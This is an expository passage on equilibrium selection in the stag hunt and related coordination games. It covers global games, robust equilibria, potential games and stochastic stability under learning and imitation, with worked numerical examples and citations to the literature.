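Harsanyi and Selten's criteria assume that both hunters know every payoff exactly, that each knows the other knows, and so on without end. Real hunters would have to estimate what a deer is worth. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, let each player observe the payoffs with a small private error. They called this a global game because chance draws the game from a class of possible games. With two players and two actions, only one way of playing is left as the error shrinks toward zero.

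### A stag hunt with an unknown bonus

Suppose anyone who hunts stag gets an extra amount *t*, whatever the other hunter does. *t* can be negative, and when *t* = 0 the game is the usual stag hunt.

| Own choice | Partner plays stag | Partner plays hare |
|---|---|---|
| stag | 90 + *t* | 20 + *t* |
| hare | 65 | 60 |

If the partner plays hare with probability *q*, the expected advantage of stag over hare is

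25 + *t* − 65*q*.

Above *t* = 40, this is positive even if the partner is certain to play hare, so stag is dominant, meaning it is better whatever the partner does. Below *t* = −25, it is negative even if the partner is certain to play stag, so hare is dominant. In between, stag-stag and hare-hare are both strict equilibria.

Each hunter sees only a private signal, which is *t* plus an error. In the version in *Global Games* (Morris and Shin 2000), the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the players consider every value of *t* equally likely before they see their signals. A hunter with signal *x* therefore expects *t* to be *x* on average. He thinks his partner's signal is equally likely to be above or below *x*, with a standard deviation of √2 · σ.

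A hunter with a signal below −25 hunts hare whatever he expects of his partner. If his signal is exactly −25, there is at least an even chance that his partner's signal is below −25 and that she hunts hare. The advantage of stag is then at most 25 − 25 − 32.5 = −32.5, so he hunts hare too, and so does anyone with a slightly higher signal. If σ is 5, this argument rules out stag for every signal up to −16.9. A hunter with a signal just above −16.9 must then expect hare from any partner whose signal is below −16.9, so the boundary moves up again. The same reasoning works downward from 40, where stag is dominant.

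| Round of reasoning | Hare at every signal below | Stag at every signal above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −25.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | −16.9 | 31.9 |
| 3 | −11.2 | 26.2 |
| 4 | −7.0 | 22.0 |
| 5 | −3.8 | 18.8 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 10.9 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 7.8 |

We get from one boundary *k* to the next boundary *x* by solving 25 + *x* = 65 · Φ((*k* − *x*)/(√2 · σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The boundaries converge to 7.5 from both sides. A hunter whose signal is exactly at the common switching point *t* thinks his partner's signal is equally likely to be above or below it, so *q* is one half. He is indifferent only if 25 + *t* − 32.5 = 0, which gives *t* = 7.5.

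The potential is now 25 + *t* at stag-stag and 40 − *t* at hare-hare. These are equal at *t* = 7.5, the same number as before. The hunters therefore play the equilibrium with the higher potential, which is also the risk-dominant one.

This reasoning assumes only that the hunters never use a dominated strategy and expect the same of each other, not that they play an equilibrium. *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) describes the general principle. If each player's best choice rises with the choices of the others, the highest and lowest equilibria bound all the strategies that survive this elimination, so when there is only one equilibrium, each player has only one surviving strategy.

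Smaller errors don't move the switching point. With σ at 0.5 instead of 5, the first step is 1.4 instead of 8.1, so reaching 7.5 takes more rounds. But if σ is exactly zero, the boundaries never move, and any switching point from −25 to 40 is an equilibrium.

At the original payoffs, where *t* is 0, hunters with small errors almost always see signals below 7.5, so they hunt hare and get 60 each instead of 90. Stag-stag is better for both hunters than hare-hare whenever *t* is above −30, so they play the worse equilibrium at every *t* between −25 and 7.5. Just below 7.5, each gets 37.5 less than they would from stag-stag. Morris and Shin find similar losses in their investment game, where investing would be efficient throughout the range in which both equilibria exist, but players invest only in the upper half of it.

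### Why near-certainty is not enough

Small errors matter because they prevent the hunters from being nearly sure, at every level of beliefs about beliefs, that hare isn't dominant. Suppose σ is 0.75 and both hunters see a signal of exactly 0. Each is at least 99% sure that *t* is above −25, which means hare isn't dominant. Each is also at least 99% sure that the other is at least 99% sure of this. The same holds through ten levels but fails at the eleventh, because at every level a hunter has to allow for a partner who saw a slightly lower signal. Smaller errors increase the number of levels, but the number is always finite.

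An event is common *p*-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does, and so on. Morris and Shin show that in this global game, if *p* is more than one half, it is never common *p*-belief that *t* is above any given number. If it is common *p*-belief that the payoffs are those of a certain game, the players can coordinate on any *p*-dominant equilibrium of that game. For hare-hare a *p* of 5/13 is enough, but stag-stag needs 8/13, which is more than one half, so private signals can't create the common *p*-belief it requires.

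Players don't have to think through all these levels to act as the theory predicts. Morris and Shin give a shortcut for games with two actions and identical payoffs. Each player estimates *t* from their own signal, treats every possible share of the others choosing a given action as equally likely, and picks the better action.

The shortcut works because a player at the switching point doesn't know how his signal ranks among the others. With *n* hunters, his signal is the lowest with probability 1/*n*. Slight uncertainty therefore leads to the same threshold as the potential, 1/*n*, when a stag hunt needs every hunter.

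For a very large number of players, Morris and Shin prove the result under five conditions:

- The advantage of the higher action never falls as more of the others choose it.
- The advantage never falls as the state of the world improves.
- If every share of the others is equally likely, a player is indifferent in exactly one state.
- Each action is dominant in sufficiently extreme states.
- Expected payoffs vary continuously with signals and beliefs.

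If all states are equally likely beforehand and each player's payoff depends on their own signal, the outcome is unique for signal errors of any size. If prior beliefs take another smooth form and payoffs depend on the true state, play approaches the same outcome as those errors shrink to zero, under slightly stronger technical conditions.

### Runs on banks and currencies

Economists adopted global games quickly because many of their models of financial crises had two equilibria, which left them unable to predict when a crisis would happen. Morris and Shin describe lenders who can leave their money in a project or take collateral worth, say, 0.4 for each unit they are owed. Suppose the project repays 1 per unit if no more than 30% of lenders leave, and nothing otherwise. A lender at the switching point considers every share of departures equally likely, so he expects only 0.3 from staying,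 less than the collateral, and he leaves. The project fails, although everyone would have got 1 if all had stayed.

Better collateral lets lenders recover more if the project fails but also makes them leave sooner. In Morris and Shin's numerical example, when collateral is poor, improving it slightly makes the debt less valuable.

Bank runs have a similar structure. In a model by Goldstein and Pauzner that Morris and Shin summarise, the more a bank promises to people who withdraw early, the less is left for those who wait. The bank must weigh this against the insurance that early payment provides. The incentive to wait doesn't always rise with the number who wait, so the standard proof that there is only one equilibrium fails. Goldstein and Pauzner instead prove uniqueness for uniformly distributed errors.

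Suppose speculators who attack a currency pay 4 and gain 10 if its fixed exchange rate collapses, which happens if at least half of all speculators attack. When they know all this exactly, everyone attacking and nobody attacking are both equilibria. When each speculator's information contains a small private error, a speculator at the switching point expects success with probability one half, so the expected gain of 5 exceeds the cost and speculators attack. If larger reserves raise the necessary share to 70%, the expected gain falls to 3 and nobody attacks. An attack by everyone would still succeed, but the larger reserves change what speculators expect of each other.

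### Equilibria that survive any small doubt

A global game introduces one kind of doubt about payoffs. Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, ask which equilibria are robust to every kind of small doubt. They fix a game and consider all games with the same players and actions in which, with probability close to 1, every player has the original payoffs and knows it. Otherwise, payoffs can be anything. An equilibrium of the original game is robust if every such game has an equilibrium in which the players behave almost the same way.

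Stag-stag fails this test, as the following example shows. The possible situations are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, each slightly less likely than the one before. In situation 0, which may have a probability of one in a million, hare is dominant for the row player. In all the others, both hunters have the usual payoffs. The column player can't tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on. The row player recognises situation 0 but can't tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on.

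When the column player knows only that the situation is 0 or 1, she thinks 0 is slightly more likely, so she expects hare with a probability above one half. Hare is her best reply to any probability above 5/13. The row player, who can't tell situation 1 from situation 2, then also expects hare with a probability above one half. The same reasoning applies to every later situation, so nobody ever hunts stag, although the payoffs are normal 999,999 times in a million. Kajii and Morris call this an infection argument and trace it to an example by Ariel Rubinstein. The argument doesn't work against hare-hare. If stag were dominant in situation 0, the column player would expect stag with a probability only just above one half, and she would need a probability of 8/13 to switch to stag.

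Kajii and Morris prove that an equilibrium is robust if it is the game's only correlated equilibrium, or if it is *p*-dominant with a separate probability for each player and these probabilities add up to less than 1. The probabilities add up to 10/13 at hare-hare and 16/13 at stag-stag. In almost every game with two players and two actions each, exactly one equilibrium is robust, and if there are two pure equilibria, it is the risk-dominant one. Larger games may have no robust equilibrium. In one of Kajii and Morris's examples, with three players and three actions each, even a unique, strict equilibrium isn't robust.

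The *p*-dominance condition gets harder to meet as the number of players grows. In the minimum-effort game, where *c* is the cost of a unit of effort, the highest effort is *p*-dominant when *p* is at least *c*, and the lowest when *p* is at least 1 − *c*. With ten players, the condition therefore shows that the highest effort is robust if *c* is below 0.1 and the lowest if *c* is above 0.9, but it doesn't determine whether either is robust at costs in between.

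Ui (1998) proves in *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games* that if a finite game has an exact potential with a single maximiser, that maximiser is robust, provided that any player with unusual payoffs has a dominant action. In the ten-player minimum-effort game, the lowest effort is therefore robust in this sense at every cost above 0.1.

The proof is short. Take the expected value of the potential over all situations, and choose the strategies of the players with normal payoffs to maximise it, while the others play their dominant actions. These strategies form an equilibrium for the same reason that a potential maximiser does in the original game. The maximum is at least as high as it would be if all normal players chose the potential maximiser. In the stag hunt, where the potential is 40 at hare-hare, 25 at stag-stag and 0 otherwise, let ε be the probability that some payoffs are unusual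 and *P* the probability that the hunters end up at hare-hare. Then

40(1 − ε) ≤ 40*P* + 25(1 − *P*),

so *P* is at least 1 − (40/15)ε. If payoffs are unusual 1% of the time, there is an equilibrium in which both hunt hare at least 97.3% of the time.

Ui points out that the theorem doesn't exclude other robust equilibria. He also leaves open whether the restriction to dominant actions makes a difference. Satoru Takahashi took up this question in a 2020 article, *Non-equivalence between all and canonical elaborations*, where "canonical" refers to the restricted case.

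Morris and Ui (2002) unify the two approaches in *Generalized Potentials and Robust Sets of Equilibria*. Their generalised potential assigns values to groups of outcomes instead of single outcomes. If one of a player's groups of actions gives the highest expected value under his beliefs about which groups the others will choose from, that group must contain a best reply in the actual game. When one group of outcomes has the highest value, the correlated equilibria within it form a robust set, which means that every slightly perturbed game has an equilibrium close to one of them. Both *p*-dominant equilibria whose probabilities add up to less than 1 and unique potential maximisers are special cases.

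In one of Morris and Ui's examples, two players each have three actions. If both choose from the first two, one player gets 3 and the other gets 2 when their actions match, and the reverse when they don't. If both choose the third, they get 1 each. All other combinations give both players 0. The only strict equilibrium is for both to play the third action, but the generalised potential selects the first two actions. Within these, the only equilibrium is for both players to mix evenly, which gives each an expected 2.5, more than the 1 they get in the strict equilibrium.

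### When the shape of the errors matters

In *Equilibrium selection in global games with strategic complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003) prove that vanishing errors leave a single outcome in global games with any number of players and actions. Whether that outcome depends on how the errors are distributed is a separate question. In Yildiz's account of the proof's assumptions in *Global Games*, a single number describes the state of the world, and each player sees it with an independent, bounded error. Higher actions become more attractive to a player when others choose higher actions or when the state is higher. The lowest action is dominant in very low states and the highest in very high ones, and payoffs change smoothly.

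The distribution of the errors can still determine which outcome remains. Morris and Shin cite a symmetric two-player, four-action game and Carlsson's three-player, two-action game as examples. Another is a model of currency attacks with one large speculator and many small ones, where the outcome depends on whose information is better.

If a game has a robust equilibrium, the distribution of the errors doesn't affect which outcome is selected. Small errors are a form of slight uncertainty about payoffs, so the game with errors always has an equilibrium close to the robust one. If only one outcome survives as the errors shrink, it must be the robust equilibrium. Yildiz considers games that have a potential in every state, under the assumptions of Frankel and colleagues. He states that if each player's payoff has a single peak in his own action, the outcome selected in the limit maximises the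 potential for any distribution of the errors, except possibly at states where play jumps. The distribution doesn't matter in the minimum-effort game, in any two-player game with two actions, or in any two-player game with three actions and symmetric payoffs.

### Public information

The derivation for the stag hunt assumed that the hunters had no shared information about *t*. Suppose instead that both read the same forecast, and that *t* is normally distributed around it with standard deviation τ. Translated into the units of the stag hunt, Morris and Shin's condition for a unique equilibrium at every possible forecast is

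65² · σ²(σ² + τ²) / [τ⁴(σ² + 2τ²)] ≤ 2π.

If the forecast has a standard deviation of 10, the private errors must have a standard deviation below about 5.2. If the forecast's standard deviation is 1, that limit falls to about 0.055. Private information therefore has to improve roughly with the square of the improvement in public information. Otherwise, the hunters again have several equilibria at some forecasts.

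Public information also matters when the equilibrium is unique. With a standard deviation of 10 for the forecast and 2.15 for the private errors, hunters who read a forecast of 0 hunt stag only if their best estimate of *t* from the forecast and their private signal is above 12.4. If the forecast is 20, they hunt stag at any estimate above −0.6. A hunter who estimates *t* at 0 after reading a forecast of 20 hunts stag because he knows that his partner has read the same forecast and has probably seen a higher private signal.

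Yildiz shows that this effect can persist as both kinds of error become arbitrarily small. If they shrink at the right relative rates, a suitable forecast can select either equilibrium at any *t* between the two dominance regions. But as the errors shrink, such a forecast has to be off by a growing multiple of its typical error, and a hunter whose estimate agrees with the forecast still switches at 7.5.

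Market prices can generate public information. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) lists work by Atkeson, by Angeletos and Werning, and by Hellwig, Mukherji and Tsyvinski in which prices do this and restore multiple equilibria. If better private information also makes prices more informative, private signals may never become precise enough relative to public ones to ensure a unique equilibrium. Past events can also provide public information. In a model of repeated currency attacks that Yildiz describes, everyone sees whether the exchange rate survived, and if fundamentals looked strong enough at the outset, there are equilibria with any number of further attacks.

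### Beliefs that select stag

The infection argument can also lead to stag if we change the probabilities. Suppose stag is dominant for the row player in situation 0, and each situation is half as likely as the one before. The column player, who can't tell 0 from 1, now expects stag with probability 2/3. This is more than 8/13, so she hunts stag. By the same reasoning, the row player hunts stag in situations 1 and 2, and repeating the argument shows that both hunt stag in every situation.

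This doesn't contradict the robustness of hare-hare, because situation 0 now has a probability of one half, too high to count as a small doubt. But suppose the hunters are in situation 100. Both know that the payoffs are normal, both know that the other knows, and so on for 99 levels. Anyone who questioned them about their beliefs would struggle to distinguish them from hunters with common knowledge of the payoffs.

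Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved a general version of this result in 2007. If an action survives the repeated elimination of dominated strategies, as both stag and hare do in the original game, a change in the players' beliefs at very high levels is enough to make it the only action that survives. The result holds when the players can imagine circumstances in which each action is dominant. Global games select hare-hare at *t* = 0 because of how they generate these high-level beliefs, which an economist can't check by asking people what they think the payoffs are.

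*A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (Bergemann, Morris and Veiel, 2024) determines how similar the players' information has to be in two situations to guarantee similar equilibrium outcomes in every game. With high probability, the players must have approximate common knowledge that their beliefs in the two situations are close, meaning common *p*-belief with *p* near 1. Agreement on any finite number of levels of beliefs about beliefs isn't enough. If the hunters had approximate common knowledge that *t* is 0, perhaps from a reliable public announcement, both stag-stag and hare-hare would remain equilibria.

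## Which equilibrium do learning and imitation reach?

Most people look at what others did last time and respond to it or copy whoever did best, rather than working through levels of beliefs about beliefs. They also sometimes make mistakes. Theorists model this as a process that runs for many rounds and ask where it ends up, or where it spends most of its time. The answer depends on how players learn and what kinds of mistakes they make.

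### Without mistakes, the starting point decides

Suppose players revise their strategies one at a time, each switching to a best reply to what the others are currently doing. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, shows that this process can settle in a single state only if that state is a strict equilibrium. It can settle in any strict equilibrium, however inefficient.

In a population of 21 hunters with the usual stag hunt payoffs of 90, 60, 20 and 65, each hunter plays against all 20 others, using the same action against everyone. Hare is the best reply if more than 5/13 of the others hunt hare, which means at least 8 of the 20. If seven or fewer of the 21 hunt hare, everyone moves to stag, and if nine or more do, everyone moves to hare. With exactly eight, the stag hunters want to switch to hare, while the hare hunters, who face only seven other hare hunters, want to switch to stag. Everyone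 ends up at hare if a stag hunter moves next and at stag if a hare hunter does. If all 21 choose their first action by coin toss, they end at all-hare about 87% of the time.

In the minimum-effort game, each player's best reply is the lowest effort among the others. Suppose three people start at efforts of 3, 5 and 7. If the person at 3 revises first, she moves up to 5 and the group settles at 5. If either of the others revises first, he drops to 3, and then no one person can raise the group's minimum.

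An economist using this model has to know the history of play to predict the outcome. This changes if players sometimes make mistakes, because the group will then eventually leave any equilibrium.

### Log-linear learning

In 1993 Blume analyzed a rule now called log-linear or logit learning. In each round, one randomly chosen player revises and picks each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power *b* × payoff, given what the others are doing. At *b* = 0 players choose at random, and as *b* grows they come closer to always choosing a best reply. The more a mistake lowers a player's payoff, the less often he makes it. At *b* = 0.1, a hunter whose partner hunts stag wrongly picks hare 7.6% of the time, a mistake that lowers his payoff by 25. If the partner hunts hare, he wrongly picks stag only 1.8% of the time, because that mistake lowers his payoff by 40.

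In a potential game, we can work out exactly how often each outcome occurs in the long run. Let μ(*s*) be the share of time spent at outcome *s*, and let *s*′ be an outcome that differs from *s* only in the action of player *i*. The process moves from *s* to *s*′ when player *i* gets to revise and picks the new action. The probability of this is proportional to *e*^(*b* · *u*ᵢ(*s*′)), and the probability of the reverse move is proportional to *e*^(*b* · *u*ᵢ(*s*)). The constant of proportionality is the same in both cases, because the other players' actions are the same. Moves in the two directions are therefore equally frequent if

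μ(*s*′)/μ(*s*) = *e*^(*b*[*u*ᵢ(*s*′) − *u*ᵢ(*s*)]) = *e*^(*b*[φ(*s*′) − φ(*s*)]).

The second equality is the definition of a potential function. One distribution satisfies this condition for every such pair of outcomes at once:

μ(*s*) = *e*^(*b*φ(*s*)) / (sum of *e*^(*b*φ) over all outcomes).

If play moves from one outcome to another as often as it moves back, for every pair of outcomes, the shares stay constant. Mistakes make it possible to get from any outcome to any other, so only this distribution stays constant, and the starting point stops mattering in the long run. Blume shows that moves balance in this way under log-linear learning only if the game has a potential.

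In the two-player stag hunt, the weights at *b* = 0.1 are *e*⁴ = 54.6 for hare-hare, *e*^2.5 = 12.2 for stag-stag and 1 for each mismatch.

| *b* | Hare-hare | Stag-stag | Mismatches | Average payoff per hunter | Average rounds to get from stag-stag to hare-hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 58.8 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 79.4% | 17.7% | 2.9% | 64.8 | 28 |
| 0.3 | 98.9% | 1.1% | under 0.01% | 60.3 | 3,600 |
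| 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.01% | 60.0 | 540,000 |

As mistakes become rarer, the hunters spend almost all their time at the outcome with the highest potential. They earn less at *b* = 0.3 than at *b* = 0.1, because at 0.1 they spend about a sixth of their time at stag-stag, which more than makes up for the few rounds they waste on mismatches.

### Counting mistakes

An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time players spend there stays above zero as the probability of mistakes approaches zero. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced the idea in 1990. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and Young, in a separate article the same year, applied it to models where individual players make mistakes, and every mistake has the same small probability ε, however much it lowers the player's payoff. To find the stochastically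 stable equilibrium of such a model, one counts the mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium.

If all 21 hunters hunt stag, eight of them have to switch to hare by mistake before hare becomes a best reply for anyone. If all of them hunt hare, 13 have to switch to stag by mistake. In a version where hunters revise one at a time, as in Blume's survey, the long-run odds of all-hare against all-stag are

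((1 − ε)/ε)^(13 − 8).

With a mistake probability of 10%, all-hare is 9⁵, or 59,049, times as likely as all-stag. As ε goes to zero, this ratio grows without limit, so only all-hare is stochastically stable. The counts of 8 and 13 come from the basins of attraction, which are 5/13 for stag and 8/13 for hare, so counting mistakes selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in symmetric two-action games with large populations. Log-linear learning selects the same equilibrium in the two-player version because it also has the higher potential.

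The two methods can disagree in larger games. One example is the minimum-effort game with ten players, efforts from 1 to 7 and a cost of 0.05 per unit of effort. If everyone is at 7, a single mistake is enough to bring the group down to 1, because each player's best reply to one person at 1 is to choose 1 too. Getting back up to 7 takes nine mistakes, because the tenth player wants to raise her effort only after all the others have raised theirs. Counting mistakes therefore selects the lowest effort, as it does for any group of three or more and any effort cost between 0 and 1.

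In log-linear learning, however, the payoff lost through a mistake also matters. The player who drops from 7 to 1 loses 5.7, while the nine players who climb from 1 to 7 lose only 0.3 each, or 2.7 in total. When *b* is large, the nine small mistakes are therefore more likely than the single large one, and log-linear learning selects the highest effort, 7, which also maximizes the potential.

### Copying the successful

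Players can imitate without knowing the game's payoffs, as long as they see how well others are doing. In a 1996 model by Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo, players meet in random pairs and then copy the action that earned the highest average payoff. This can favour the efficient equilibrium.

Suppose 20 hunters all hunt hare. If two switch to stag by mistake and happen to meet each other, they earn 90 each while everyone else earns 60. The others see that stag did better and copy it, so two mistakes and a lucky match are enough to reach all-stag. Leaving all-stag takes more mistakes. A single hare hunter among stag hunters earns 65 and their partner gets only 20, but the average stag hunter still earns more than 65. At least six hunters have to switch to hare, and each has to meet a stag hunter, before the average payoff from stag falls below 65.

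With more hunters, two mistakes are still enough to reach all-stag, while the number needed to leave it grows in proportion to the population. All-stag is therefore the stochastically stable equilibrium. An imitator who sees two stag hunters earn 90 copies them without considering whether his own next partner will hunt stag. A hunter who chose a best reply to the whole population would keep hunting hare, because 18 of the 20 still do.

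### How long is the long run?

A long-run prediction is of little use if it takes longer to come true than anyone will play. In the two-player stag hunt, moving from stag-stag to hare-hare takes about 2*e*^(25*b*) rounds on average when *b* is large, so the time grows exponentially as mistakes become rarer.

Larger populations take much longer to switch equilibria. If the 21 hunters start at all-stag, reaching all-hare takes about 11,000 individual revisions on average when they err 10% of the time, and about 240 billion when they err 1% of the time. The lower error rate makes the prediction for the distant future far more precise, but the hunters stay at all-stag for any realistic period.

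Blume qualifies this using a population of 25 in a similar game. Players who choose entirely at random take about as long to all end up using the same action as players who choose at random one time in ten. The wait is therefore due partly to the number of people who have to change and partly to the rarity of mistakes. Blume also argues that the long-run prediction can be useful even if transitions are slow, because someone who comes across a process that has already been running for a very long time will most likely find it in the stochastically stable state.

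Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, bound the number of rounds that log-linear learning needs in a general potential game before the expected potential is close to its maximum. Players must err rarely enough that the best outcome is more likely than all the others combined. Each additional player multiplies the number of outcomes, so *b* must grow roughly in proportion to the number of players. With the potential scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound grows like *e*^(4*b*), which makes it exponential in the number of players. They point out that this is unavoidable without further assumptions, because finding the maximum of a potential is computationally hard in general.

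If the players are interchangeable, the bound grows only as a power of their number. A similar guarantee holds when players see their payoffs with a little noise, or compare only two actions in each round. But Maddux and colleagues use "efficient" to mean having the highest potential, so in the stag hunt their theorem bounds how long the hunters take to reach hare-hare.

### Faster change in noisy groups and on networks

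Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, show that the wait can be short even in a large population where everyone interacts with everyone, provided that mistakes aren't too rare. To see why, suppose a very large population in the stag hunt uses the log-linear rule with *b* = 0.1, and everyone starts with stag. Of those who revise first, 7.6% choose hare. Once 16% hunt hare, 19% of those who revise choose it. The share choosing hare stays larger than the share already hunting it until about 98% of the population hunts hare. Reaching 90% takes about 12 revisions per hunter, however many hunters there are.

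This requires no unlikely run of mistakes, because stag hunting can't persist in the population with this much noise. If *b* is above roughly 0.114, the share hunting hare settles at a low level, and only an unlikely run of mistakes can push it past the threshold.

Change can also be fast when people respond only to their neighbours. Suppose 1,000 hunters stand in a circle and each plays only against the two next to him. Hare is a best reply if at least one neighbour hunts hare, since 1/2 is more than the required share of 5/13. If everyone hunts stag and one hunter switches to hare by mistake, both his neighbours want to switch. If one of them does so before the first hunter corrects his mistake, each has a neighbour hunting hare, so both stay with hare, and the change spreads around the circle without further mistakes. If all 1,000 played against each other instead, leaving all-stag would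 take 385 mistakes. In the circle, leaving all-hare takes about 500 mistakes, because a hunter wants to hunt stag only if both neighbours do.

Glenn Ellison concluded in 1993 that history determines the outcome when everybody interacts with everybody, but that the risk-dominant equilibrium is a realistic prediction when people interact with small sets of neighbours. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, found that the waiting time for the risk-dominant equilibrium depends on the shape of the network rather than the number of neighbours. The waiting time is exponential in a quantity that stays bounded as the network grows if people are linked only to others nearby, as on a line or a grid. In a random network where everyone has the same number of links, that quantity grows in proportion to the number of people, unless the advantage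 of the risk-dominant action is large.

Montanari and Saberi explain the difference with a grid where each person has four neighbours and adopts a new action if at least two of them have. This is also the rule for hare in our stag hunt, because two out of four is more than 5/13 and one out of four is less. A rectangular block of hare hunters in a population of stag hunters doesn't grow by itself, since each person just outside it has only one neighbour in the block. But if one of these people switches by mistake, the person next to him then has two neighbours hunting hare and switches too, and so on until the block has gained a whole row. A large enough block usually grows faster than mistakes shrink it. In a random network, a small group of hare hunters has too many links to outsiders to sustain itself.

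The shape of a network is often unknown and keeps changing, so Young and Kreindler, in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, looked for bounds on the speed of diffusion that don't depend on it. They studied networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, and found that if a new action's payoff advantage is large enough, the expected time it takes to spread has an upper limit that doesn't grow with the size of the network. In *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues established a bound that holds for networks of any structure.

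### Mistakes that depend on the situation

Counting mistakes gives the right answer only if mistakes are about equally likely whichever equilibrium people are playing. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, doubt this. If mistakes represent experiments, people who already earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to experiment, while people in the worse equilibrium may do so in the hope of reaching the better one.

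In their example, players get 8 each if both choose the first action and 6 each if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the one who chose the first action gets 0 and the other gets 4. In a large population, about 40% of players have to err to leave the better equilibrium and about 60% to leave the worse one, so the worse one is selected when mistake rates are equal. If the mistake rate is instead ε where the second action is the best reply and ε^*a* where the first is, the better equilibrium is selected when *a* is above 3/2.

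The same can happen with the 21 hunters. If they err 10% of the time when hare is the best reply but only 1% of the time when stag is, all-stag is about 3,600 times as likely as all-hare. Leaving all-stag still takes fewer mistakes than leaving all-hare, but each mistake is much less likely.

Bergin and Lipman prove that small mistake rates that vary with the state can bring long-run play as close as desired to any long-run distribution of the process without mistakes. For each strict equilibrium, one such distribution puts all its weight on that equilibrium, so any strict equilibrium can be selected. A theorist who wants a sharper prediction therefore needs a theory of why people err.

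The theorem relies on mistake rates that shrink at different speeds. If players in one state always err three times as often as in another, the ratio stays fixed as both rates go to zero, and the selection doesn't change. Blume describes a broad class of rules that all select the same equilibria in symmetric two-action games. Under these rules, the odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the difference in payoffs, and not on which action is which. Log-linear learning and equal mistake rates both belong to this class. The rule followed by hunters who experiment less because they are satisfied with 90 is outside the class, since their choices depend on how much they earn as well as on what they would lose by switching.

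On networks, even rules within this class can select different equilibria. Blume gives examples of small networks in which leaving either equilibrium takes two mistakes. Both equilibria are therefore stochastically stable when all mistakes are equally likely, but log-linear learning selects only the risk-dominant one.

### Patience, partners and timing

The players in these models respond only to current payoffs. Blume let players also care about future payoffs and correctly anticipate how others would revise, and found that this foresight does not lead hunters to stag. If players are patient enough and mistakes are rare enough, the only equilibrium of this larger game is for everyone to choose the risk-dominant action whenever they can revise, whatever the others are doing.

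How people meet matters more. In another of Blume's models, each player keeps the same partner for a while, earns payoffs continuously from that match, and can change strategy during it. A short-sighted player then responds to one partner instead of the whole population. Two matched stag hunters have no reason to worry about hare hunters elsewhere, and both all-stag and all-hare are stochastically stable.

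Timing also matters, as in the load-balancing example, where simultaneous moves can put every job on one machine. In another example from Penna, two players each want to connect to the same destination. Each has a direct link priced at 2, and a link priced at 1 connects the two players. Players who use the same link split its price. If both use their direct links, each pays 2. If only one switches to going through the other's location, that player pays 1 for the connecting link and 1 for half of the other's direct link. That player still pays 2, but the total for both players falls from 4 to 3. If both switch at once, however, they use all three links and pay 2.50 each. This outcome isn't an equilibrium, yet the players keep returning to it in the long run, however rare mistakes become, because each switch is a best reply to what the other player had been doing.

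In the stag hunt, allowing both hunters to revise at once doesn't change which equilibrium is selected. The easiest way out of each equilibrium is still a single mistake, which lowers the payoff of the hunter who makes it by 25 at stag-stag and by 40 at hare-hare.

### Rules designed to find the efficient equilibrium

An engineer who programs the players can choose how they learn. Penna credits Bary Pradelski and Peyton Young with a 2012 learning process that reaches Nash equilibria with the highest social welfare in general games. In 2014, Jason Marden, Young and Lucy Pao published a simpler rule that finds the outcome with the highest total payoff, whether or not it is an equilibrium.

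In the rule by Marden and his co-authors, each player is either content or discontented. A content player repeats the same action and very rarely tries another. If her payoff changes, she usually becomes discontented. A discontented player picks actions at random. After each one, she becomes content with probability ε^(1 − *u*), where ε is small and *u* is the payoff she has just received, on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher payoff therefore makes her more likely to become content and keep repeating that action.

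Dividing the stag hunt's payoffs by 100 puts them on this scale. With ε = 0.01, two discontented hunters who happen to choose stag both become content with a probability of 0.01^(0.1 + 0.1), or about 40%. If they happen to choose hare, the probability is 0.01^(0.4 + 0.4), or about 2.5%. Once content, they are about equally unlikely to leave either equilibrium, because a single experiment by one hunter changes the payoffs of both and usually starts the search again. The hunters therefore spend most of their time at stag-stag, the equilibrium they accept more readily, and the share of time they spend there approaches 100% as ε goes to zero.

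The players don't need to know the game or observe each other. Each only has to remember her own last action and payoff. However, all of them have to follow the rule, even when it isn't in their interest. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule leads to mutual cooperation, where each player gets 5. A player who tries defecting gets 6, so a selfish player would keep defecting. Under the rule, the experiment usually leaves both players discontented, and they search until they are cooperating again.

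Pradelski and Young's rule is closer to ordinary self-interest, because a player whose experiment raises its payoff may adopt the new action. Play can therefore settle only where no player can gain by switching alone, so in the prisoner's dilemma it settles at mutual defection. In games with several pure equilibria, the rule selects the one with the highest total payoff. Both results hold when there are no exact coincidences among the payoffs and no group of players is cut off from the influence of the rest. They also describe the limit as experiments become very rare, so play may take a long time to reach the predicted outcome. Such rules are better suited to controlling routers or wind turbines than to describing people, because a designer can install the same program in every device and put the devices' payoffs on a common scale.

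### Learners who like risk

All the best-reply models above assume that players compare expected payoffs. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, published in September 2026, replace the expected payoff of an action with

(1/*r*) × ln(expected value of *e*^(*r* × payoff)).

This formula gives extra weight to high payoffs when *r* is positive, making the player risk-seeking, and to low payoffs when *r* is negative, making the player risk-averse. As *r* approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary expected payoff.

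Their example is a small stag hunt:

| Own choice | Partner chooses action 1 | Partner chooses action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| action 1 | 4 | 0 |
| action 2 | 2 | 3 |

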